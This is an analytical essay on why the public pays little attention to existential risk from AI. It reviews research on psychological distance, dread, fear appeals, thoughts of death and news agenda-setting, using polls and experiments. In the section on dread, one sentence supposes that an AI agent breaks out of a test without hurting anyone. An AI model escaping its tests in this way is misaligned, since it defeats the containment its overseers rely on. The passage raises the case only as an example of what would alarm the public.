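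Contrary to prediction, people described the actions of those close to them more abstractly than the actions of those less close. Calderon and colleagues traced this to a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions were also more flattering (securing a house sounds better than turning a key), and people prefer to say flattering things about those they are close to. After a correction for this, the effect disappeared.

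Earlier experiments were too small to detect effects of this size. Half had 70 participants or fewer, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 SD takes nearly 5,000. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected published studies failed to replicate in a separate project with 6,513 participants in total.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply to the 78-laboratory study, defends the theory. It attributes that study's results to inattentive participants, poor translations and people answering in a second language, and reports a new experiment that did find an effect of time. Inattention is an unconvincing explanation, because leaving out the 17% who failed a comprehension check hardly changed the estimates. Poor translations should have made the results differ between countries, but results varied between laboratories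 little more than would be expected by chance. The case for an effect of time is stronger, because the estimate rises to 0.12 SD after allowing for the flattering descriptions. Distance in time may well make people think slightly more abstractly, but an effect that small cannot explain why hardly anyone names AI as the country's main problem.

### The argument that AI catastrophe is too remote

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to talk about everyday harms instead of extinction, partly because they think extinction is too remote to engage people. The argument needs three premises:

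1. People neglect dangers that seem distant or abstract.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so they don't see how soon AI could become dangerous.
3. People engage with information that touches their own lives, and nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue for the last two and largely assume that people neglect distant dangers. They also think people avoid reminders of death, but that is a point about fear and would apply equally to a nearby danger.

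Construal level theory concerns how people picture distant events. A guest who thinks about love a year before a wedding, for example, has not lost interest in the wedding. So even if the theory had passed every test, it would not establish that people neglect distant dangers.

Research on climate change gives a more direct test, because communicators have worried about its perceived distance for years. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) describes the usual complaint that familiar images show faraway animals most people have never encountered, so the problem seems remote. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about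 it, and attempts to make it feel closer don't reliably lead to more action. Perceived closeness also hasn't made the issue a high priority for Americans, who name it as the country's main problem about as rarely as they name technology.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because people can connect climate change with a flood or heatwave they remember, whereas loss of control over AI offers nothing similar. AI itself is more familiar. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, half of Americans said it affected their daily lives "some" or "a lot", and only 17% said it didn't affect them at all. But the catastrophe seems far off, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider it unlikely. People who ignore an event they think improbable are not making a psychological error. To change their minds, a campaigner has to give them reasons to think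 the event is more probable, which a more personal message doesn't do.

The second premise concerns exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying by the same factor. The classic illustration is a chessboard with one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, doubling on each square. The first half of the board holds about 4 billion grains and the whole board about 18 quintillion. Suppose the length of the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every four months and has just gone from half an hour to an hour. Someone who expects it to grow by another half hour every four months will predict five and a half hours in three years, but if the doubling continues, it will be 512 hours.

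Experiments have found this bias since the 1970s, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that it affects even highly educated people who know about it. They argue that the bias makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, because readers have no intuitive grasp of what happens when AI speeds up the development of better AI.

This is possible, but they don't test it. People show the bias when they extrapolate for themselves, but a scenario extrapolates for them. Readers may still not believe the scenario's ending, either because they have no intuition for the growth or because they doubt it will continue. Explaining the arithmetic won't resolve that doubt, because it is a disagreement about AI.

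In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. This is some indirect evidence that people project AI progress in straight lines. Yet 80% of the same respondents were concerned about AI, so underestimating its speed has evidently not made them complacent.

Trippenbach and colleagues base their third premise on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. In a typical experiment, people judge whether words such as "shy" describe them, and later recall more of those words than of others they judged only by sound or meaning. The effect concerns memory, so it is weak evidence about why people ignore a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues apply it to the suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, arguing that people responded strongly because any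 parent can imagine losing a child and any adult can remember feeling alienated as a teenager. That seems to be part of the explanation, but the stories were also new, shocking and widely reported.

### The case of *The Day After*

Films about nuclear war suggest that people can engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film, shows a nuclear attack and its aftermath in ordinary towns in Kansas and Missouri. No such war had ever happened, and the risk was about as close to existential as a risk gets, but Trippenbach and colleagues count the film among those that changed public opinion and policy.

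A footnote acknowledges this difficulty and responds to it. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and pictures of the destruction were widely known. Many millions more people had lived through the Second World War, when bombing burned down cities across Europe and Asia, and people who remembered it built the early movement against nuclear weapons. In 1983, a film about nuclear war could therefore still draw on lived experience, whereas a film about an AI takeover cannot.

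The reply is more convincing for the movement of the 1950s than for the film's audience. By 1983 the war had been over for 38 years. Most Americans had been born since then, and few of the rest had seen a bombed city. They knew Hiroshima from photographs, as a later generation knows killer robots from films. If photographs can make a danger feel real without personal experience, the self-reference effect explains little of the audience's response.

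Viewers of *The Day After* already knew from Hiroshima that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city, and they knew that the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the film could focus on what an attack would mean for a farmer or a nurse in Kansas. A film about losing control of AI has to convince its audience that the danger is real while also showing the consequences, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that many viewers would group it with science fiction such as *The Terminator*. *The Day After* is therefore evidence against the view that people must have lived through something like a danger to take it seriously, but it doesn't show how much they need a real precedent to believe that a danger is real.

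### The As-If Machine experiments

A randomised experiment can show more directly whether bringing a risk into someone's own life changes their views. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report two such experiments, neither about AI risk. They built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances, and the program uses the answers to write an opening, work out how that future might affect them, and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, a language model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

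The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. Participants wrote about needing a specialist and learning that the next appointment was 14 months away, because the government had cut the grants for training such doctors. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made story on the same subject. In the science funding experiment, the story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, and in the satellite experiment, it was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The other group used the same program to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colors. Afterwards, everyone rated how close the issue felt, for instance whether they could clearly imagine it affecting them personally, and answered policy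 questions.

| Writing about one's own life, compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: policy attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a ready-made story | 0.36 SD | 0.16 SD | 0.38 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Writing about something irrelevant | 0.80 SD | 0.10 SD (may be chance) | 0.90 SD | 0.67 SD |

The gain in closeness was almost identical in the two experiments and came mostly from people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had very little to do with them. Many who wrote about satellites said they had not realised how much they depended on satellites, often because their card or phone payments stopped working in the story. But compared with reading a ready-made story, writing one shifted attitudes to satellite security more than three times as far as attitudes to science funding. If attitudes follow a bell curve,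 about 71% of those who wrote the satellite story would score above the average reader of the NATO scenario, compared with 56% for science funding.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the preceding two years. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding but only 0.7% for satellites, and participants in the science experiment mentioned their existing views about twice as often in their comments. In that experiment, attitudes moved by 0.32 SD against the ready-made story among people who knew little about the subject, and hardly at all among those who knew more.

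These clues all fit the explanation, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, and the experiments differed in other ways. Participants in the satellite study answered seven questions about the issue's importance, spending, and their willingness to oppose cuts. Those in the science study answered only two, one about the government's budget and one about how much American science had benefited them over the past decade. A story about future cuts gives people no obvious reason to change their answer to the second question. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked whether the gap could be explained by how well the questions matched the story, and it did not seem to be. The comparison would still be easier to trust if both experiments had used similar questions.

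In the science study, people who felt closer to the issue were more supportive of funding. From this link, the researchers estimate that the extra closeness produced by the writing task raised support by 0.33 SD compared with irrelevant writing. But the task raised support by only 0.10 SD overall. Either it also lowered support by about 0.23 SD in some other way, or the estimate exaggerates the influence of closeness.

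Participants' comments hint at how the task could have lowered support. About 13% of the critical comments came from people who had concentrated on their own predicament and thought less about science funding as a policy. For example, a man trying to see a doctor may spend six minutes angry at the hospital instead of thinking about funding. It is equally plausible that the estimate is too high, because people who already favour science funding probably find it easier to imagine how cuts would hurt them. Part of the link would then come from support increasing closeness. The researchers measured both at the same time and acknowledge that they cannot show that one caused the other.

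Concrete detail also had drawbacks. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons participants gave both for the story working and for it failing, since some could picture it and others thought it absurd. More than a third of the critical comments on the satellite story called it implausible, and one person found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved further in that experiment, so a story can evidently persuade despite such complaints.

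How far this applies to AI depends on how settled people's opinions about AI are. Partisan divisions seem weak, since about half of Americans agree with neither party on AI policy. In this respect AI seems more like satellites than science funding, although it gets far more news coverage than satellites. Loss of control would probably draw even more complaints about doomsday than a cyberattack did. Participants answered right after writing, so the results don't show whether the changes last.

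### One's own job and everyone else's

Polls show that workers worry much more about AI taking other people's jobs than about losing their own. Losing one's own job is about the most personal harm people expect from AI, so this gap suggests that how close a harm is to someone doesn't determine how much they worry about it.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried in September 2026 that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected this over 20 years. Quinnipiac asked about both national and personal prospects in a March survey, in which 70% of adults expected fewer job opportunities but 30%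 of those with jobs were concerned about their own. Among workers, 71% of those in white-collar jobs and 73% of those in blue-collar jobs also expected fewer opportunities, so pessimism among retired people doesn't explain the gap between national and personal expectations.

These polls don't prove that workers are deluding themselves, although psychologists have often found that people think misfortune is more likely to happen to others. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who thought their own job was safe. Employers can also cut opportunities by hiring fewer people, which badly hurts people looking for their first job without harming anyone who already has one. Gen Z, the youngest adults in Quinnipiac's poll, were the most likely to expect a decrease in opportunities, at 81%.

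To detect a bias, a pollster would have to ask workers how likely they are to lose their own jobs and how likely the average worker is to lose theirs. Even then, if AI threatened mainly a few occupations, most people could truthfully say their risk was below average.

Worry about one's own job can grow, and in Quinnipiac's polls it grew proportionally faster than pessimism about job opportunities in general. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%, while the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

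Concern is also much more common when the question includes the family. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Some of the increase is expected because the question covers more people. A person with a 30% chance of worrying about each of two earners, independently, would have a 51% chance of worrying about at least one. But worries about two jobs in the same home tend to go together, and many households have only one earner or none, so part of the increase may arise because people find it easier to imagine a husband or daughter losing a job than losing their own.

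In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, a larger share than that of workers concerned about their own jobs. The two questions were loosely worded and went to different samples six months apart, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, the result does not fit well with the view that people worry only about what affects their own lives. Someone with savings and a useful trade may expect to find another job if AI takes their current one, yet still worry about even a small chance of human extinction.

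## Dread, fear and the sense that something can be done

Some dangers alarm people because of the kind of harm they threaten, even when they seem remote. Psychologists call this reaction dread, the feeling that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on people. Dread helps explain which risks people worry about, but frightened people may act on a warning, avoid it or dispute it. What they do seems to depend partly on efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that they can take part in it.

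### Which hazards people dread

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to judge how risky many different hazards were, including bicycles, X-rays, pesticides and nuclear power. People then rated each hazard on characteristics such as whether people choose to be exposed to it, whether they can control the harm, and how well scientists understand it. By the time Slovic reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987), the group had ratings of 81 hazards on 18 characteristics.

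Many of these ratings were correlated. People mostly saw the hazards they thought uncontrollable as fatal, catastrophic and involuntary too, so one score can stand for all four. Slovic used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions, and found two main ones, dread and unfamiliarity, which he called "unknown risk". Hazards score high on unknown risk when they are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by scientists and the public. Nuclear power scores high on both dimensions, and bicycles score low.

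Expected deaths cannot explain how strongly people react to some of these hazards. In one early study, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, even though they estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year. Experts, whose rankings roughly followed annual deaths, put it twentieth. The students and League members evidently had a possible disaster in mind, which is reasonable, because deaths in an average year are a poor measure of a hazard that does most of its harm in rare catastrophes.

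Slovic also thought that people treat an accident with an unfamiliar technology as a signal that worse accidents will follow. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but the public reaction cost the nuclear industry far more than the damage to the reactor did. An AI agent that breaks out of a test without hurting anyone could cause alarm for the same reason.

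In the study of 30 hazards, ratings of dread and of how often an accident would be fatal predicted people's risk judgments almost perfectly, partly because the researchers compared average ratings for each hazard, which hides disagreement between individuals. The ratings also don't group into the same two dimensions for every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used nine of the standard ratings to study American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences went together in all four cases, but in two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. If AI is like those two cases, a warning that people could lose control of it may not arouse much dread unless readers also picture a disaster.

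### Where AI falls

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
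| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was easily the least familiar of the seven, yet the workers rated only browsing the internet as less risky. Carbone and colleagues describe generative AI as high in both dread and unfamiliarity, but its dread score is fourth of seven and only slightly above the middle of the scale. People who dreaded AI more also tended to rate it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47). Unfamiliarity had almost no correlation with perceived risk (−0.05), so novelty alone doesn't seem to make people think AI is dangerous.

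The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example. Participants were therefore comparing a tool that many of them use with a list of mostly crimes. Their answers might have been very different if the list had included an AI system that escapes human control. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) likewise describes AI as high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but bases this on earlier studies rather than new ratings of those qualities.

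An AI takeover would presumably score near the top on both dimensions. It would be catastrophic, involuntary and by definition uncontrollable, and nobody has seen one. That may be why most Americans say they are concerned about AI and human survival when pollsters ask. Dread evidently does much less to make people think of the danger unprompted, since they seldom name AI as the country's main problem.

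### One feeling, two judgments

Slovic's group also proposed that people use an affect heuristic, judging both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power will tend to think it dangerous and not very useful, and someone who likes it will tend to think the opposite. In reality, however, risk and benefit often go together, because people put up with dangerous things such as cars and strong medicines only when they are useful.

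In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits often judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing new about its risks. People also linked low risk with high benefit more strongly when they had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on a feeling. In 2022 a team led by Emir Efendić largely reproduced the effect of giving people such information, though telling them that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

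People's judgments of AI follow the same pattern. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a set of 71. Statements that people thought riskier also tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.52), and people who saw more risk on average tended to see less benefit (−0.64).

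These correlations don't show that a feeling produced both ratings. Some statements describe things that are plainly both risky and useless, such as "AI is misused by criminals", which had the highest risk score. Such statements can't easily explain the correlation across individuals, but a person may have thought it through and concluded that AI is both dangerous and overrated. There were also exceptions, such as AI creating valuable works of art, which participants thought fairly safe but nearly the least useful thing on the list.

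People's risk ratings had no clear relation to how likely they thought each development was (the correlation across the statements was 0.15, which could easily be chance). Someone who worked out risk as probability times harm should rate a likely harm as riskier than an equally bad but less likely one. But Brauner and colleagues asked only whether each development was "low-risk" or "high-risk", and many people may have taken that to mean how bad it would be if it happened.

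If the affect heuristic applies to AI, an advertisement about AI curing cancer could make people less worried about an AI takeover without mentioning it. A frightening story about a chatbot could make AI seem less useful in medicine.

### What frightened people do

The communication researcher Kim Witte published an influential account of how people respond to frightening messages in 1992, the extended parallel process model. It describes two judgments that people make in order:

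1. They judge whether the threat is serious and could affect them. If not, they ignore the rest of the message.
2. If the threat frightens them, they judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

According to the extended parallel process model, people who feel threatened and believe they can do something about it try to control the danger, usually by following the advice they are given. People who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny the threat or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them. A mother who reads about a chatbot that harmed a teenager can delete the app from her son's phone that evening. But she can do nothing at home to stop AI from killing everyone, so if she reads that it could, the model predicts that she will stop reading or tell herself that the scientists are exaggerating.

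Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this and other theories by pooling 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 SD in the recommended direction. The effect was 0.43 SD for messages that included a statement that people could carry out the advice or that it would work, compared with 0.21 SD for messages without one. If responses follow a bell curve, about 67% of people who saw a message with such a statement would score above the comparison group's average, as would about 58% of those who saw a message without one.

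Frightening messages are more persuasive when they also tell people they can do something effective about the threat, as Witte predicted, but they usually persuade even without this. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, recommendation or audience for which frightening people clearly backfired on average.

Effects varied widely between the experiments behind these averages. In one included study of smokers, a threatening message had no effect without an efficacy statement (−0.01 SD) and a large effect with one (0.81 SD). In a study that urged women to exercise, the message worked best with no efficacy statement (1.42 SD) and failed when it told the women only that they were capable of exercising (−0.11 SD), though each of these comparisons involved just 40 women. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a particular frightening message is safe just because such messages are safe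 on average.

The efficacy result also comes from comparing different experiments, which varied in many other ways. *Threatening communication*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, avoided this problem by including only the six experiments it found that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71 standard deviations). Both meta-analyses support combining a threat with a remedy, but they differ on whether a threat alone has any effect. Part of the reason may be that most of the experiments in the larger one measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

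Several of the other findings matter for warnings about AI:

- Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05 SD), though only 21 samples allowed the comparison.
- Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be changed attitudes and intentions, but had no clear effect on behaviour. Those that also stressed the audience's own risk changed all three.
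- Frightening messages worked about twice as well when they recommended something people had to do once (0.43 SD) as when they recommended something people had to keep doing (0.21 SD). Signing a petition is in the first group, and following AI policy for years is in the second.

Most of the experiments concerned health, and the average participant was 23. The 43 samples on other subjects showed a similar average effect (0.31 SD), so the general finding may well extend to AI. Efficacy is harder to apply to AI. A smoker who quits lowers their own cancer risk whatever other smokers do, but someone who writes to a senator about AI is safer only if many other people write too and the resulting law works.

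### The Oxford study of emotional appeals

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested frightening and hopeful messages about existential risk from AI on 1,200 Americans. The student randomly assigned each participant to one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

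Participants rated the level of existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and estimated its likelihood over five and ten years. They also said whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development and a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The measure of engagement was whether they intended to look for more information or start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. Participants also reported the emotions they had felt, how credible they found the article and how well they thought regulation would work.

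Only the differences between groups come from random assignment. The rest are correlations between what participants felt or believed and how they answered.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles (randomised) | Feelings and beliefs that went with it (correlations) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then mixed, then hope | More fear; finding the article credible |
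| Support for a federal regulator | Higher after all three articles than in the control group; no significant difference among the three | More fear; thinking regulation would work; finding the article credible |
| Support for a six-month pause | Largest effect from the fear article | More fear, less hope |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher after the fear and hope articles than in the control group | More fear or more hope |

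The fear article mostly changed how many people held extreme opinions about the risk. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call existential risk "extremely low", and 9% called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible, which limited its effect, but it still raised perceived risk more than the other two articles did. This counts against the idea that people who read about extinction just deny the danger.

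The student concluded that, to build support for regulation, convincing people it would work seems even more important than frightening them. This fits Witte's model, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the experiment did not assign participants to believe that regulation would work. Those who already favoured a regulator probably believed this before they read anything. Support was highest after the hope article, but the lead could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 SD or more between two articles, so the hope article may have a real advantage that the study was too small to confirm.

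Reading about other people's efforts is also different from believing that one can help. An article about promising safety research could reassure readers that someone else is dealing with the problem, which may be why those who felt more hope were less inclined to support a pause. A better test of efficacy would be to give everyone the same warning, then tell half of them about a specific law that has a good chance of passing and how to support it.

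The student wrote one article for each emotional tone, so anything else that differed between the articles could have caused the results. The student also acknowledges testing many outcomes without firm hypotheses. The study recorded what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. They rely on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes deep anxiety, and people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. On this view, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would attract attention at first, but most people would then dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in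 being able to face such messages.

In a classic experiment on the theory, Americans write about either their own death or a neutral topic such as watching television, then read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it. Those who wrote about death are supposed to prefer the writer of the flattering essay more strongly. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments on the theory found an average correlation of 0.35, or about 0.75 SD, which would be a large effect.

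In 2022 a project led by Richard Klein reported that it had repeated the essay experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 people and found no effect, whether or not the laboratories had used advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that an effect appeared when they left out laboratories with too few participants. Other researchers then reanalysed the data in many ways and found mostly evidence against an effect. The classic finding is therefore a poor basis for a campaign strategy. But the failed replication provides little direct evidence about extinction messages, because the experiment measured loyalty to a country, not whether people reject a warning.

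The meta-analysis of frightening messages provides a closer test of terror management theory, since 89 of its 248 samples involved messages that mentioned death. The theory predicts that such messages work less well when they ask people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning, and better after a delay than immediately. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for either prediction.

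When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16 SD, compared with 0.34 SD for other messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated this as no real difference because the margins of error overlapped, but they overlapped only slightly, and a standard test on the published figures gives a p-value of about .02. However, a second method of analysis led the team to the same conclusions, and the messages also differed in other ways. Mentioning death may well weaken a message at first, but the average effect was still positive, so people were not dismissing these warnings altogether.

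A majority of Americans express concern when a poll question mentions human survival outright, which also fits poorly with the claim that most people can't face the subject. But pollsters choose the subject, so people could still avoid it outside a survey. The low number of searches for "AI extinction" can't show whether they do. An experiment could test for avoidance by letting people choose between headlines about AI that are equally alarming but differ in whether they mention death.

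### Fatalism and avoiding the news

A fatalist thinks a bad outcome is coming and that nothing anyone does will change it. They could tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI and still ignore every campaign. Participants in a 2019 British study, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, felt powerless over the development of AI and thought governments and companies were in charge of it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, nearly six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

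People can feel personally powerless without being fatalists, because they may still think that a government could solve the problem. Most Americans support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and presumably few of them think such rules are pointless.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. Of those, 39% said they did so because it had a bad effect on their mood, and 20% because there was nothing they could do with the information. Both reasons resemble what Witte calls controlling fear. But the survey asked about news in general, and people may avoid reports of war and party politics while still reading about AI.

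In the Italian study of digital hazards, Carbone and colleagues sorted the workers into four groups by their ratings. One group, the "Concerned Bystanders", made up 30% of the sample. They felt moderate dread, found the threats unfamiliar and did the least to protect themselves through habits such as checking where a link leads before clicking on it. They averaged 3.53 on a five-point scale of these habits, compared with 4.13 for a group that felt more dread but understood the threats better.

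The bystanders may have felt that nothing they did would help, but they also rated their own computer expertise lowest, so they may not have known how to check a link. Dread doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, because the most frightened group, which also found the threats most unfamiliar, was more careful than the bystanders (3.84).

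## How news coverage makes a risk salient

Most people don't know anyone whom an AI system has harmed, so they learn about such harms mainly from the news. Pachur's reanalysis of estimates of causes of death suggests that coverage may do little to change people's sense of how common a danger is. The evidence is better that coverage changes which problems people think are important and what they talk about.

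### Agenda-setting

Agenda-setting is the tendency of people to think an issue more important when the news covers it more. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested for this in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters who had not firmly chosen a candidate what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and sorted the political stories from nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts by topic. Voters more often named issues that had received a larger number of prominent stories, with a correlation of 0.97.

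That figure is less impressive than it sounds because McCombs and Shaw list only five main issues, and two of them, foreign policy and law and order, made up nearly three-quarters of the prominent coverage of the five. Any two lists with the same pair far ahead of the rest will correlate strongly. The results for the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate are more informative. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own side, so they had not simply adopted their preferred candidate's priorities.

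In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested whether coverage causes the match. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch recordings of the previous evening's broadcast on four consecutive days. Without telling the viewers, they had added old stories about one national problem and cut other stories. Before the first broadcast and a day after the last, viewers answered four questions about each of eight problems: how important it was, whether the government should do more, how much they cared and how often they talked about it. The answers gave each problem a score from 4 to 20.

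In the first experiment, 13 people watched a total of 18 minutes of coverage about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 saw nothing on the subject. After adjusting for starting scores, defence scored 1.7 points higher in the first group. It rose from sixth to second among the eight problems in that group, while its rank in the other group stayed about the same. With groups this small, a difference must be at least about 0.65 standard deviations to be significant on the researchers' test, so the effect was large in this sample. But small experiments that find an effect usually overestimate its size. The score also combines concern with priority, and the researchers didn't ask viewers to name the country's main problem without a list.

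Viewers who remembered more of the added stories did not raise their scores more than other viewers did. This counts against the simplest version of the availability explanation, in which coverage works by leaving people with more examples, though how easily those examples come to mind could still matter. In the second experiment, people who silently argued with the stories raised their scores less (a correlation of −0.40), and they were mostly the people who knew most about politics.

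### Priming

Coverage can also change the standards by which people judge their leaders, an effect that Iyengar and colleagues called priming. A voter who has watched a week of stories about weak defences may then judge the president mainly on defence, even if her opinion of his defence record stays the same. To detect this, the researchers asked viewers to rate President Jimmy Carter's handling of each problem and his overall performance. If priming occurs, ratings of his handling of a problem should correlate more strongly with his overall ratings among people who saw stories about that problem.

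The second experiment, with 44 people in three groups, measured both effects:

| Problem added to the news | Agenda-setting: gain in importance over the other groups (points) | Priming: correlation with Carter's overall rating, with coverage | Same correlation, without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1.1 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Pollution | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Inflation | 0.2 (may be chance) | 0.63 | 0.39 |

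The inflation results show how priming can occur without agenda-setting. Viewers already rated inflation's importance at 18.5 out of 20, so more coverage could hardly raise it, yet their view of Carter's economic record still seemed to count for more in their overall verdict on him. The evidence for priming is weaker than the evidence for agenda-setting. With about 15 people in each group, only the gap for defence is larger than chance would easily produce, by a standard test on the published figures. In the first experiment, coverage of defence strengthened the link between viewers' ratings of Carter on defence and their ratings of his overall performance, but weakened the link with his perceived competence.

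If priming works for AI, a month of stories about chatbots and children could lead parents to judge a governor by what she did about chatbots, even if AI is far from their top priority.

### From an event to the public's response

Agenda-setting concerns how much coverage a problem gets, while Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to describe the whole route from a dangerous event to its effects on society. An event produces signals, such as an accident report or a victim's account. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and friends pass these signals on, and can strengthen, weaken or reinterpret them. People then decide what the event means and whether to act, and their actions have further effects, such as new regulations, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies.

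Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some events with few direct victims, such as the Three Mile Island accident, have enormous consequences. Signals about a risk can also weaken as they spread. Their examples of dangers that got too little public interest include smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt.

The arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit shows how news coverage can make an AI risk salient. In February 2023, police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched her old police photograph to an image from a security camera, and the victim then picked her out of a set of photographs. When prosecutors dropped the case a month later, hardly anyone beyond her family, her lawyer and the court knew about it.

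The story grew in August, when Woodruff sued and the *New York Times* covered her case. The newspaper described her arrest as the sixth known case of a false accusation based on facial recognition. All six people accused were Black. The coverage made the arrest look like part of a pattern rather than one detective's mistake. Detroit's police chief tried to narrow the issue again by blaming poor investigative work instead of the software, but he also announced tighter rules on using facial recognition that same week.

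Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, give Woodruff's arrest as an example of how left-leaning American outlets covered discrimination by AI. Their examples from right-leaning outlets include Google's Gemini chatbot drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Conservative and progressive readers could therefore both worry about biased AI but have different biases in mind.

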